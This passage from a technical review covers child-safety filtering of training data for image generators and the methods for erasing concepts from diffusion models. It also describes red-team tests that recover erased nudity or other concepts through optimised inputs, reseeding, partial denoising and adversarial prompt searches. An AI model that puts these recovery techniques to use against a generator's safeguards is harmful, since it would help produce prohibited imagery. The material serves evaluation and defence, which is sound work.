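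Filtering out children has side effects too. When Creţu and colleagues prompted their filtered models for a "mother", raters judged the women to be older than those from the unfiltered models. The model trained on filtered LAION-Face was worse at generating playgrounds, presumably because most playground pictures in a collection of faces show children. A filter with fewer false alarms fixed some of these problems and created others. Standard image-quality scores mostly did not change significantly, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the shifts.

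### Copies of training pictures

Generators occasionally memorise a training picture and reproduce it almost exactly, which can infringe copyright or expose a private photograph. OpenAI prompted a predecessor of DALL-E 2 with 50,000 captions from its training data and compared each result with the caption's original picture. Staff inspected the closest matches and found a few hundred copies, a rate below 1%. Almost all were simple graphics, and every one had many near-duplicates in the dataset, such as the same drawing of a clock at different times of day.

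Checking every pair of images for duplicates would have meant hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons. OpenAI instead sorted the images into 1,024 clusters of similar images and searched only within clusters, which found 85% of the duplicate pairs in a test. This missed duplicates that landed in different clusters, so OpenAI repeated the sorting in five different ways and found 97%. Deduplication removed almost a quarter of the dataset. Human judges slightly preferred images from the model trained on the deduplicated data, although OpenAI had worried that removing so much would harm the model.

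When OpenAI repeated the test with 50,000 prompts on the new model, it found no copies, even after searching the whole training set for matches. By the rule of three, the copying rate for prompts of that kind is at most about 0.006%, provided the search recognised every copy. This is good evidence against verbatim copying, although it comes from the developer and concerns a 2022 model.

Deduplication does much less to prevent a generator from drawing a copyrighted character. A famous character may appear in thousands of different pictures, and the model can learn the character from them even after duplicates are removed. To prevent that, a developer would have to filter out pictures of the character.

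### Permitted concepts that combine

Because generators can combine permitted concepts, a developer who wants to prevent CSAM by filtering must remove either pictures of children or adult sexual content, in addition to the CSAM itself. OpenAI researchers had tried a broader filter for GLIDE that removed every picture of a person, but they could not get the resulting model to draw people, and few customers would want such a generator. Creţu and colleagues chose to remove pictures of children because "sexually explicit conduct" is harder to define and therefore to filter.

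The researchers could not lawfully or ethically test for CSAM, so they used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in. They trained models from scratch on CC3M and LAION-Face, with and without the filter, using the design of the first Stable Diffusion versions. Recruited raters then judged whether the pictures showed a child with glasses. With the filter, a user needed 12 attempts on the CC3M model and 9 on the LAION-Face model for a 95% chance of getting at least one such picture. If attempts are independent, the filter failed on roughly 23% and 30% of them, respectively. The filter reduced the raters' confidence that they were seeing a child and raised the average apparent age from between 7 and 8 to about 15, which is still a child under the definition in EU law.

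How far the result applies to CSAM is uncertain. Glasses are common and change a picture much less than nudity does, so the real combination might be harder for a model to produce. Creţu and colleagues also counted a picture as a success when a rater was only slightly confident. But their models were small by commercial standards, and they expect larger datasets to make the combination easier, since more missed pictures remain in them. Even with these uncertainties, a 23% failure rate is not a strict enough limit for CSAM.

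### What companies promise and report

In April 2024, the child-safety organisation Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human launched a set of commitments for AI companies. Thorn (2025) lists eleven signatories, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. They promise to detect and remove CSAM from their training data, and to address the risk of "having depictions of children alongside adult sexual content" in datasets for image, video and audio generators. This wording doesn't specify a remedy, but Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* commit the company to separating depictions of children from adult sexual content.

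Portnoff and Simpson (2025), in *Safety by Design*, published the companies' accounts of their first year, which Thorn did not audit. The accounts vary a great deal in detail:

- Google reported using hash matching and classifiers, and said that in 2025 it found some CSAM while preparing datasets and reported it.
- Meta said that it filters all data for CSAM except collections that people have fully reviewed and those from platforms with evidence of standard protections. Its criteria for such platforms include their terms of use and what they say publicly about their own monitoring.
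- OpenAI said only that it takes steps to remove CSAM and other harmful content, and reduces its processing of personal data.
- Metaphysic, which makes AI video for films, said that its staff review every item and that it separates sexual content from depictions of children. It put the accuracy of its detector for sexual content at about 95% and said that its age-estimation tools generally perform worse.
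- Mistral AI said that it removes all nudity, but it relies on another company, Black Forest Labs, for image generation.

Of these accounts, only Metaphysic's describes separating children from sexual content specifically, although removing all nudity should have much the same effect. None gives the share of prohibited images that remained after filtering, which is needed to judge how well the filtering worked. Thorn's companion post, *Safety by Design* (2025), concludes that more companies need a strategy to prevent the two from being combined. It also warns that ordinary filters for adult content can miss signs specific to CSAM, so removing nudity does not necessarily remove all CSAM.

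Amazon told US Senator Chuck Grassley in a letter that in 2025 it detected 1,098,047 instances of possible CSAM, mostly or entirely in data from outside the company, and removed them before training. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, explains that these were matches with hashes of known material, not pictures that Amazon's models had generated. The true number may be lower, since NewsX reports that Amazon deliberately over-reports and that this can produce many false positives. An official at the US clearing house for such reports called the volume an outlier and said that Amazon had provided almost no information about its origin, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). The figure is evidence that Amazon scans its data and that web data can contain a lot of this material, but it leaves out whatever the scan missed, which would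 include all new material if the scan only matched known hashes.

### Filtering now or repairing later

A developer can also train on unfiltered data and edit the model afterwards. Researchers who develop editing methods tend to argue that filtering is the worse choice. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) calls retraining on filtered data expensive and notes that unsafe concepts often survive it. *ActErase* (2026) adds that a developer may then have to filter and retrain again. According to *AEGIS* (2026), filtering depends on the accuracy of detectors, while editing can remove a concept from the model itself. The first two objections fit what happened with Stable Diffusion 2.x. The third is less convincing, because a developer who edits a model still needs a detector or human judges to check whether the concept is gone.

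The drawbacks of filtering depend mainly on when it is done. If a developer is about to train a model anyway, filtering adds only the work of running the filter and the loss of some harmless pictures. Once the model exists, filtering out one more character means training it again, so editing the model is the only practical option for most late additions. Filtering therefore suits broad prohibitions that a developer can foresee, such as CSAM, and it suits nudity if the developer accepts a model that is worse at human anatomy. It cannot enforce rules about consent or licences, because these depend on facts outside the picture.

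In theory, a model that has never seen a concept should also be harder to misuse after publication than one that learned it and then had it edited out. Creţu and colleagues imitated a perfect filter by testing Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model was trained. None of their prompts produced the character. After they fine-tuned the model on pictures of it, 87 of 100 attempts showed the character wearing glasses, as requested. Fine-tuning also removed nearly all the protection of the child filter. A user needed one more attempt than with the unfiltered model on CC3M, and no more on LAION-Face. They concluded that filtering gives limited protection to models whose weights stay private and none to models with open weights.

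Creţu and colleagues show that a filtered image model can have very little resistance to relearning. They did not test an edited model the same way, so their results do not settle whether filtered image models resist relearning better than edited ones. Language models may differ, since O'Brien, Casper and colleagues argue in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that filtering the training data of open-weight language models makes their safeguards resistant to tampering.

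## Removing a concept from a trained model

Erasing a concept from a trained model should stop the model from generating that concept without changing its other images, but these two goals conflict. Some methods retrain part of the denoiser, while others use a formula to calculate new values for a few weight matrices. Steering methods leave the weights unchanged and correct the denoising as each image is generated.

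### Retraining the denoiser

Rohit Gandikota and colleagues introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) in 2023, and later methods reuse its training target. ESD keeps a frozen copy of the original model as a reference and retrains a second copy.

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of a noisy picture $x$ under the original model without a prompt, and $p(c\mid x)$ the probability that $x$ shows the concept $c$. ESD aims for a model with

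$$p_{\text{new}}(x)\propto \frac{p(x)}{p(c\mid x)^{\eta}},$$

so that pictures that clearly show the concept become rare. The number $\eta$ sets the strength. Taking logarithms and gradients, and using Bayes' rule to replace $p(c\mid x)$, gives

$$\nabla\log p_{\text{new}}(x)=\nabla\log p(x)-\eta\,[\nabla\log p(x\mid c)-\nabla\log p(x)].$$

A denoiser's noise prediction is approximately such a gradient, multiplied by a negative number that depends only on the step. The same relation therefore holds for the predictions, and the training target is

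$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon(x,t)-\eta\,[\epsilon(x,t,c)-\epsilon(x,t)].$$

ESD uses a frozen copy of the model to measure how the concept's name changes the prediction. It then reverses this change and trains a second copy to give the result whenever it receives the name.

Suppose that for one value in the picture the original model predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "Van Gogh". With $\eta=1$, the retrained model's target for that prompt is $0.2-0.3=-0.1$. Classifier-free guidance then magnifies the reversal. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the original model uses $0.2+7.5\times0.3=2.45$, while the retrained one uses $0.2-7.5\times0.3=-2.05$, provided its prediction without a prompt has not changed.

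Pushing away from a concept leaves open what the model draws in its place. Many methods therefore choose a replacement, called an anchor, such as "a man" for a named politician. *A Concept is More Than a Word* gives their general objective, which in the notation used here is to minimise

$$\|\epsilon'(x,t,c_e)-\epsilon(x,t,c_a)\|^2+\|\epsilon'(x,t,c_p)-\epsilon(x,t,c_p)\|^2,$$

averaged over noisy pictures and steps. Here $\epsilon'$ is the retrained model, $c_e$ the concept to erase, $c_a$ the anchor and $c_p$ a concept to preserve. The first term makes the model treat the politician's name like "a man", and the second penalises changes to everything on a list of preserved concepts. Such training typically takes thousands of updates.

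The developer must also choose which parameters to retrain. Changing only the cross-attention layers mostly alters how the model responds to words, while changing other layers alters how it draws in general. Xiang and colleagues compared several choices when they erased Van Gogh's style. Retraining only the parts of cross-attention that process the text, about a fifth of the attention parameters, left the style recoverable in 46% of cases in a test that used no text. Retraining all the attention layers reduced this to zero. The smaller change also did more damage to ordinary pictures.

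### Calculating new weights

In a cross-attention layer, two matrices transform each text vector. The key matrix affects which regions of the picture respond to a word, and the value matrix determines what information those regions receive. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which Gandikota and colleagues published in 2024, replaces these matrices without any training.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, write the UCE objective as a least-squares problem. Let $W$ be one of the original matrices and $W'$ its replacement. Put the text vectors of the concepts to erase in the columns of $C_1$, their anchors in $C_*$ and the concepts to preserve in $C_0$. UCE then minimises

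$$\|W'C_1-WC_*\|^2+\|W'C_0-WC_0\|^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution directly:

$$W'=W\,(C_*C_1^{\top}+C_0C_0^{\top})\,(C_1C_1^{\top}+C_0C_0^{\top})^{-1}.$$

The inverse exists only if the listed concepts span all the dimensions of the text vectors. Otherwise a developer has to add more concepts or a small correction.

As a toy example of the formula, suppose text vectors have only two numbers, with "Van Gogh" at (1, 0), "painting" at (0, 1) and "Monet" at (0.8, 0.6), and $W$ initially leaves every vector unchanged. The developer wants "Van Gogh" to produce the output of "painting". The table shows the results of preserving only "painting" and of also trying to preserve "Monet".

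| Word | Original output | Preserving "painting" | Preserving "painting" and "Monet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.32, 0.68) |
| painting | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.24, 0.76) |
| Monet | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) | (0.40, 1.00) |

The first edit works exactly as the developer intended for "Van Gogh", but it also erases the first number of "Monet" because the two vectors are similar. If the developer adds "Monet" to the preserved list, no single matrix can meet all three requirements. The formula produces a compromise that leaves about a third of "Van Gogh" and still removes half of the first number of "Monet". Real text vectors have hundreds of dimensions, which leaves enough room for a few edits, but conflicts build up as the list grows.

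Sun and colleagues propose restricting the edit to a rotation. They multiply $W$ by a matrix $P$ with $P^{\top}P=I$, which preserves all lengths and angles within the layer. They base this on a small experiment with pictures of cats. Halving all the weights hardly changed the cat, rotating the whole layer slightly changed what the picture showed, and rotating each column separately ruined the picture. This suggests that the directions of the columns encode the meaning, and that the model depends on the angles between them.

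The best rotation also has a direct solution. One computes $M=W(C_*C_1^{\top}+C_0C_0^{\top})W^{\top}$, splits it by singular value decomposition into $U\Sigma V^{\top}$, and sets $P=UV^{\top}$. When there are many targets, the method turns the space they span away from directions that the anchors don't use, instead of matching each name to its own anchor. Restricting the edit to a rotation makes it less precise. In the toy example, no rotation could send both "Van Gogh" and "painting" to (0, 1), because they start at right angles and rotations preserve angles. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the edited model may draw something between the target and the anchor.

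They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by erasing 100 celebrities at once. A face-recognition program then checked 500 pictures of the erased celebrities and 500 of others. The table gives their results alongside those of four of the seven methods they compared. RECE is another closed-form method, and MACE combines a formula with fine-tuning.

| Method | Erased celebrities recognised | Other celebrities recognised | Time to erase |
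|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99% | 98% | n/a |
| ESD | 19% | 24% | 30 minutes |
| UCE | 59% | 77% | 2 seconds |
| RECE | 0% | 22% | 25 seconds |
| MACE | 8% | 92% | 30 minutes |
| Sun and colleagues | 3% | 94% | 4 seconds |

UCE reduced recognition to 2% when it had only ten celebrities to erase, so its failure at 100 fits the explanation that the demands conflict with each other. RECE's perfect score on the erased celebrities is misleading because the model had largely stopped drawing recognisable people. The rotation method did best overall, but its recognition rate of 3.44% is still high for prevention. If attempts were independent, a user who simply typed a name 20 times would have about an even chance of getting at least one recognisable picture.

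### Steering while the picture forms

In 2023, Patrick Schramowski and colleagues introduced Safe Latent Diffusion, which redirects the guidance when denoising moves towards an unwanted concept. Newer methods differ in what they correct.

*ActErase* replaces activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes on the way to its prediction. The developer first runs the model on prompts with the target concept and on unrelated ones, and records the activations in the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the picture separately. A score then estimates how important each activation is for both kinds of prompt. The program builds a mask $M$ that selects activations whose score for the unrelated prompts is above a threshold but lower than their score for the target. During later generation it uses

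$$x_{\text{new}}=M\odot x_{\text{avg}}+(1-M)\odot x,$$

where $x$ is the current activation, $x_{\text{avg}}$ the stored harmless average and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Only the selected activations change. Without the mask, the method also removed nudity, but picture quality collapsed.

The main nudity test used I2P, a collection of 4,703 user prompts that often produce inappropriate pictures without directly asking for them. A detector found 665 exposed body parts in pictures from the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, 182 after UCE, 123 after ESD and 6 with the activation method. Almost half of the original 665 were armpits, bellies and feet, which the EU definition does not count as intimate, so the total mixes harmless and prohibited exposure. However, the more serious categories also fell almost to zero with the activation method.

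Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, steer with a set of prototypes, each of which represents one typical form of a concept. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Write 400 prompts that contain the concept, and a copy of each prompt without it.
2. Generate four pictures from every prompt, using the same seeds for both versions, and encode them with CLIP. Subtracting one encoding from the other leaves mostly the concept.
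3. Group these differences into 16 clusters, and train an artificial prompt to match the centre of each cluster.
4. When a user sends a prompt, find the closest prototype $p$. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, subtract its effect at every step.

The last step adds a term to the guidance formula:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon(x,t)+w\,[\epsilon(x,t,c)-\epsilon(x,t)]-\beta\,[\epsilon(x,t,p)-\epsilon(x,t)].$$

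This resembles a negative prompt, except that the program chooses the unwanted text and the user cannot leave it empty. If no prototype is similar enough, the program generates the picture as usual. This protects permitted prompts from interference, but the program does not correct a prompt that leads to prohibited content without resembling any prototype.

Cai and colleagues give the preparation time as 5.7 seconds. This presumably leaves out the time to make the 3,200 pictures needed for each concept, which would be almost an hour at their reported speed of about one second per picture.

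### Why broad concepts are harder

A cartoon character has a name and a fairly constant appearance, whereas "violence" covers bloodshed, gunfights and riots, which look different and are described in different words. Cai and colleagues argue that most erasure methods still represent each concept by a single signal. In their examples, two earlier methods removed blood but still produced gunfights and riots.

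If the forms of a concept lie in separate regions of the model's vector space, a single vector can cover one region well or fall between them. A stronger correction would affect more of the concept, but also more permitted pictures. Prototypes avoid some of this trade-off because each correction can be specific. Cai and colleagues used 16 prototypes for each unsafe concept, two for each cartoon character and one for each artistic style. When they varied the number for sexual content, erasure improved markedly at 16, but the pictures matched their prompts less well. With 32 or more, prompt matching recovered and suppression stayed competitive.

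On I2P, their method reduced the share of pictures that a detector flagged as inappropriate from 35.6% to 5.2%. The next-best method, TRCE, reached 5.7%. The share fell from 54.5% to 1.7% for sexual prompts, but only from 42.1% to 10.1% for "shocking" ones, presumably because sixteen prototypes are still too few to cover such a vague category.

Sun and colleagues' figures also suggest that broad concepts are harder to remove than narrow ones. UCE cut recognition of ten celebrities from 94% to 2%, but cut detected nudity only from 52% to 24%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the celebrity prompts contained the names while many of the nudity prompts never mentioned nudity. Broad concepts may look harder to remove partly because testers prompt for them less directly.

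Erasing a narrow concept can also work less well when the prompt doesn't name it. *A Concept is More Than a Word* used a judging model to score how closely pictures resembled the video-game character Mario, from 0 to 100. After erasure with a method called AP, pictures from the general test prompts scored 12.7, while pictures from prompts that could evoke Mario without naming him scored 38.1.

### Using more than a keyword

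Several methods from 2026 therefore describe the target in more detail. *A Concept is More Than a Word* proposes Diversified Unlearning, which adds to existing methods. When the existing method retrains the denoiser, Diversified Unlearning replaces the single name with about 20 prompts that put it in ordinary contexts. "Henry Cavill waving" is paired with the anchor "a man waving", so the model learns to drop the actor and keep the gesture. When the existing method edits cross-attention, full prompts would erase the gesture too, so Diversified Unlearning instead mixes a very small amount of related text (0.1% in the main experiments) into the vectors for the name.

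The paper tested this addition on five existing methods, all on Stable Diffusion 1.4. For ten celebrities, it lowered the resemblance score from 11.8 to 5.5 with ESD and from 29.5 to 13.5 with a method called ACE. The paper calls the improvement consistent, but its tables contain exceptions. With UCE, the addition made Mario more recognisable (26.6 instead of 21.8) and, when the ten celebrities were erased, made the model worse at drawing other people. With ACE, it raised the number of exposed body parts from 39 to 49. Very detailed scene descriptions also weakened erasure, probably because the person was only a small part of the prompt.

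*Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses pictures as well as text to represent the concept being removed. Its method, TICoE, has a language model write many descriptions of the concept, such as "gothic church" and "church tower" for churches. Each update uses a random weighted average of their text vectors. The weights are never negative and always add up to one, so the average stays among the descriptions and doesn't drift into unrelated meanings. The original generator also makes reference pictures of the concept, which the method processes at three sizes to capture both detail and overall layout. The training target is the same as in ESD.

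Reference pictures may teach the model to avoid a shape or setting that permitted objects share. For example, a hand holding a gun looks somewhat like a hand holding a camera. Li and colleagues therefore measured how well the model could still generate similar objects. The table shows some of their results, including those for Co-Erasing, an earlier method that also uses pictures. The tench in the table is a freshwater fish. FID, or Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the statistics of two sets of pictures, and a lower score is better.

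| Method | Guns still drawn in the basic test | Cameras preserved after erasing guns | Goldfish preserved after erasing tench | FID after erasing guns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | n/a | 93% | 98% | n/a |
| ESD | 2% | 68% | 76% | 31.8 |
| UCE | 8% | 87% | 60% | 35.6 |
| Co-Erasing | 0% | 40% | 48% | 35.9 |
| TICoE | 0% | 92% | 96% | 30.9 |

ESD already removed almost all the guns in the basic test, so TICoE's main advantage there is that it leaves similar objects intact. The percentages are consistent with only about 50 to 70 pictures per object, so small differences are unreliable, but the gap between 40% and 92% is far too large to be chance.

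### Training on edited pictures

Xiang and colleagues define the replacement with a picture instead of a word. They edit a copy of each picture that shows the concept, leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. For example, they replace Van Gogh's colours with realistic ones, swap a celebrity's face for another, or cover nudity with clothing.

Let $z_s$ be the compressed source picture, $z_r$ its edited copy and $z_t=\alpha_t z_s+\sigma_t\epsilon$ the source with noise $\epsilon$ added. A noise prediction $\hat\epsilon$ amounts to guessing that the clean picture is $(z_t-\sigma_t\hat\epsilon)/\alpha_t$. Setting this guess equal to the edited copy gives

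$$\hat\epsilon=\frac{z_t-\alpha_t z_r}{\sigma_t}=\epsilon+\frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t}(z_s-z_r).$$

In the second form, the model's target is the true noise, as in ordinary training, plus an extra amount wherever the source and the copy differ. This extra amount turns the source into the copy.

Training applies this target both with the prompt and without one. After training with the prompt alone, the style could still be recovered in 66% of cases in the test that used no text. Adding training without a prompt cut this to zero but damaged ordinary pictures, raising FID from 14.0 in the original model to 22.0. A retention term, which keeps predictions for the edited copies close to those of the original model, lowered FID to 14.7. The whole procedure took 14 minutes on one data-centre processor.

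On ordinary prompts, the share of pictures a classifier recognised as Van Gogh's style fell from 76% to zero. The test apparently used 50 pictures, so by the rule of three the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. The experiments covered only one artist, one celebrity and nudity. For nudity, the retrained model sometimes added clothes and sometimes drew a blur over the body. The blur prevents the prohibited picture but leaves the user with one of little use.

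### What else the model loses

Most papers measure side effects on captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and report FID and the CLIP score, which estimates how well a picture matches its prompt. As with data filtering, these scores can miss damage to the concepts most at risk. UCE and Co-Erasing had nearly the same FID after erasing guns, but UCE preserved 87% of cameras and Co-Erasing only 40%. Few everyday captions describe something that looks like a gun, so damage to such objects hardly affects the average. A developer should separately test concepts similar to the target, including people with similar faces or artists from the same period.

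Methods that erase a concept more completely often do more damage to other concepts. In *ActErase*, STEREO completely removed all four target objects, but a classifier recognised other objects in only 39% to 60% of pictures. The paper's activation method left up to 4% of the targets and kept 78% to 85% of the other objects. When it was used to erase nudity, pictures generated from general captions looked about as good (FID hardly changed) but followed their prompts slightly less closely (the CLIP score fell from 31.4 to 30.4).

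Another problem with comparing methods is that authors usually run their competitors' methods themselves or copy published results. Cai and colleagues report that AdaVD, a steering method, reduced flagged pictures in I2P's sexual category from 54.5% to 2.7%. *ActErase* reports that the same method left 582 of 665 exposed body parts and badly damaged the pictures. The two papers used different detectors and slightly different versions of Stable Diffusion, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. One of them may have used settings that did not suit AdaVD. Even copied numbers can differ. For violence after ESD, Cai and colleagues list 6.3% and *ActErase* lists 16.7%, though both cite the same earlier paper.

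### Old models and newer ones

Most of these results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, which date from 2022. Researchers keep using them because they are small and open, and older methods have published results on them. Xiang and colleagues and *A Concept is More Than a Word* report their main results on version 1.4 alone, and Li and colleagues add only versions 1.5 and 2.0.

Evidence on transformer models is thinner. Cai and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 with three sets of prompts designed to get around safeguards. The original model produced prohibited content for 60% to 72% of the prompts in each set, and prototype guidance reduced this to 31%, 9% and 8%. *ActErase* reports that nudity fell from 7.1% to 0.3% of pictures on Stable Diffusion 3, although the unmodified Stable Diffusion 3 already produced it half as often as version 1.5. Sun and colleagues had to edit other layers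 in FLUX.1 dev because it has no separate cross-attention, and their main evidence for that model is example pictures.

Even these newer models date from 2024. None of the six papers presents main results for a generator inside a chat product, so the product's provider would have to test whether any of these methods works there.

### Choosing a method

Closed-form editing suits a long list of names that changes often, because each new edit takes seconds. Some papers accurately call it "training-free", but unlike steering, it changes the model's weights. Retraining takes longer but can use more detailed information about what to remove, such as pictures. Steering is convenient for a hosted service, where the provider controls the program and can adjust the strength without replacing the model. All three methods require access to the model itself, so a company that only buys pictures through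 another provider's API cannot use them.

| | Retraining the denoiser | Closed-form editing | Steering during generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Usually minutes to over an hour, with no extra work per picture afterwards | Seconds, with no extra work per picture afterwards | From no preparation to about an hour, and sometimes slower generation |
| Access to weights | Must be able to train them | Must be able to read and replace selected matrices | Must control the running model, and may need to read its weights, but does not change them |
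| Reversibility | The developer can restore a saved copy. Later fine-tuning may also bring the concept back. | The same | Anyone who controls the program can switch it off. |
| Typical side effects | Damage to objects, people and styles that resemble the target, and lower picture quality without a retention term | Changes to words with similar text vectors, with more conflicts as the list grows | Weaker match to the prompt, unnecessary corrections to permitted requests, and no correction when the method fails to detect the concept |

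## Checking whether the concept is gone

Suppose a developer erases churches from a model, prompts it for "a church" and gets a meadow. The model may have lost the ability to draw churches, or the edit may only have blocked the usual route from the word to the picture, and the meadow is consistent with both. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that a diffusion model draws something coherent even when the prompt is a meaningless string of letters. A picture without the concept therefore shows only that this prompt did not produce it.

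Lu and colleagues distinguish "guidance-based avoidance", in which prompts no longer lead the model to the concept, from "destruction-based removal", in which the model loses the ability to generate it. The difference matters most where people can use the model in other ways, for example by uploading a photograph or running the model on their own computers. For a hosted service that accepts only typed prompts, avoidance may be enough if the developer has blocked every way of typing the request.

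A single picture of a church is good evidence that the model can still draw churches, but failing to get one, even after many tries, shows only that those tests did not bring the ability out. Testers therefore start with the obvious request and move on to less direct ones. What the model draws instead is another clue. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, models edited with two of the more destructive methods often drew one consistent replacement, while those retrained with ESD drew more varied pictures. The researchers attribute the consistency to guidance that still steers the model toward the missing concept, so it draws the nearest thing it can. But they acknowledge that a model that merely avoids a concept can also produce consistent replacements.

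### The name and other ways of asking

The easiest test is to prompt for the concept by name. Lu and colleagues used seven methods to erase each of ten kinds of object and three painting styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then ran this test. A classifier recognised the concept in at most 4.4% of the pictures from any method. A model that fails this test has not lost the concept, but passing is weak evidence that the concept is gone, because developers usually train the model to ignore the name.

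The next step is to reword the request with synonyms, nicknames, other languages and descriptions that avoid the name, as in the earlier test with Mario. The test wording also has to be new, because testing a model on the same 20 synonyms used to train it doesn't show how it handles other synonyms. In *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026) used a language model to turn stock phrases about artistic styles and celebrities into 3,000 varied prompts for each concept, and set aside 600 of them for testing.

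### More than one seed

In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much the random starting noise matters. They ran each of 200 prompts from a nudity benchmark with the benchmark's fixed seed and then with 20 random seeds, producing 200 and 4,000 pictures respectively per erasure method. They used the Open-NSFW2 classifier to count the failures.

The overall failure rate hardly changed when random seeds replaced the fixed one. It went from 14.0% to 12.75% for ESD and from 35.5% to 33.5% for UCE. One seed per prompt was therefore enough to estimate the average, but not to tell which prompts were safe. Among prompts that had passed with the fixed seed, other seeds produced nudity in 7% of pictures for ESD and 25% for UCE. The highest rate was 55%, for Forget-Me-Not, a method that had barely reduced nudity.

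These percentages are shares of pictures, and the share of prompts that can fail may be higher. If every prompt that passed had the same 7% chance of failing, about 77% of them would fail at least once in 20 attempts. If the failures were concentrated in a few prompts, the share could be as low as 7%. ESD's failures are somewhat concentrated. The 172 prompts that passed account for about 240 of its 510 failures, so the 28 that had failed account for the other 270 or so and produced nudity roughly half the time. Using many prompts and few seeds is therefore still the best way to estimate the average, but a tester needs many seeds for a particular prompt before calling it safe.

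Komaei Koma and colleagues also propose a remedy. At each training update, their program generates 20 pictures from different starting noise and retrains the model on the four that a classifier rates as most likely to show nudity. This cut ESD's failures from 510 to 201, and those of another method, ACE, from 491 to 60. Erasure worked less well on the newer models they tested. FLUX.1 dev produced nudity in 39% of pictures before erasure, 25% after an existing method and 18% with the remedy added.

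### Inputs other than text

A model that ignores a word may still respond to other inputs. Lu and colleagues tried several:

- an optimised input, a vector that a program searches for and that need not correspond to any word;
- a picture of the concept with part of it masked, which the erased model has to fill in;
- a half-finished picture, for which the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model does the rest;
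- extra noise at every step, which lets the generation process wander further from its usual path.

The table shows how often the classifier recognised the erased concept in four of the tests, and how often it recognised unrelated concepts the model was supposed to keep. Task Vector fine-tunes the model towards the concept and then shifts the weights in the opposite direction. Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at generating the concept.

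| Method | Concept's name | Optimised input | Half-finished picture (5 steps) | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 3.6% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD, whole denoiser | 1.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 36.5% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
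| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

All seven methods look successful in the first column. The next three columns suggest that UCE, RECE and both versions of ESD mostly just stopped the name from producing the concept. The other three methods removed more of the concept, but not all of it. STEREO's rate rose from 3% to 21% when the original model ran ten steps instead of five, and the Task Vector model could still fill in a recognisable *Starry Night* when part of the painting was masked.

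Some of these tests may overstate how much of the concept the model retains, because the input contains information about it. Researchers originally developed the search for optimised inputs to make models draw new things, such as a user's own pet, so a success could come partly from the example pictures used in the search. The 0.6% for gradient ascent shows that the search cannot force a concept into every model, although that model was badly damaged. A good control would be to run the same tests on a model that never learned the concept.

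The masking test has a more obvious problem because the classifier judged the whole picture, including the part the testers had supplied. It recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of cases for every method, compared with 78% for the original model. A similarity score for the masked area alone is more informative. It fell from 29.5 for the original model to 26.9 for UCE and 22.7 for STEREO.

In the extra-noise test, the testers made several pictures and kept the one closest to the concept, so its rates cannot be compared with those for a single attempt. But even a widely used sampler that adds ordinary amounts of noise brought the concept back in 13% to 20% of pictures for UCE and the two versions of ESD. A developer who tests with one sampler and ships another could therefore get a very different failure rate without changing the weights.

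### Adversarial prompts

Some programs also search automatically for prompts that make an erased model generate the erased concept. Lu and colleagues used one that succeeded in 4% to 27% of cases, depending on the erasure method. In Komaei Koma and colleagues' tests on nudity, a search with access to the model's weights succeeded in 76% of cases against ESD and 3% against ACE. Another search, without that access, succeeded in 46% of cases against ESD and 0.2% against ACE.

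The attack success rate against ACE was 0.2%, but the same model produced nudity in 12% of pictures from the benchmark's ordinary prompts. The searched prompts were less effective against this model than the ordinary ones, so a low attack success rate can't replace a test with ordinary prompts.

The result also depends on how long the search runs. Mansi and colleagues attacked three erased versions of SD-Turbo, a fast relative of Stable Diffusion, with limits of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. With 100 queries, the success rate was zero for all three, which could have been reported as perfect erasure. With 10,000, it was 8% for ESD, 60% for a steering method called TraSCE and 65% for UCE, and all three rates were still rising.

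Developers can train against such attacks. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) found that adversarial training significantly improved resistance to harmful prompts. But testing a model with the kind of attack used in its training will overstate its resistance.

### What else has gone

A model that could no longer draw anything recognizable would pass every test so far, so it is just as important to measure whether a model can still draw unrelated concepts. In the last column of Lu and colleagues' table, the three methods that best resisted recovery kept only 52% to 60% of unrelated concepts, while the rest kept 70% to 75%. In Komaei Koma and colleagues' study, a method called SalUn had the lowest failure rate of any existing method, about 2%, but also the worst scores for picture quality and for matching the prompt.

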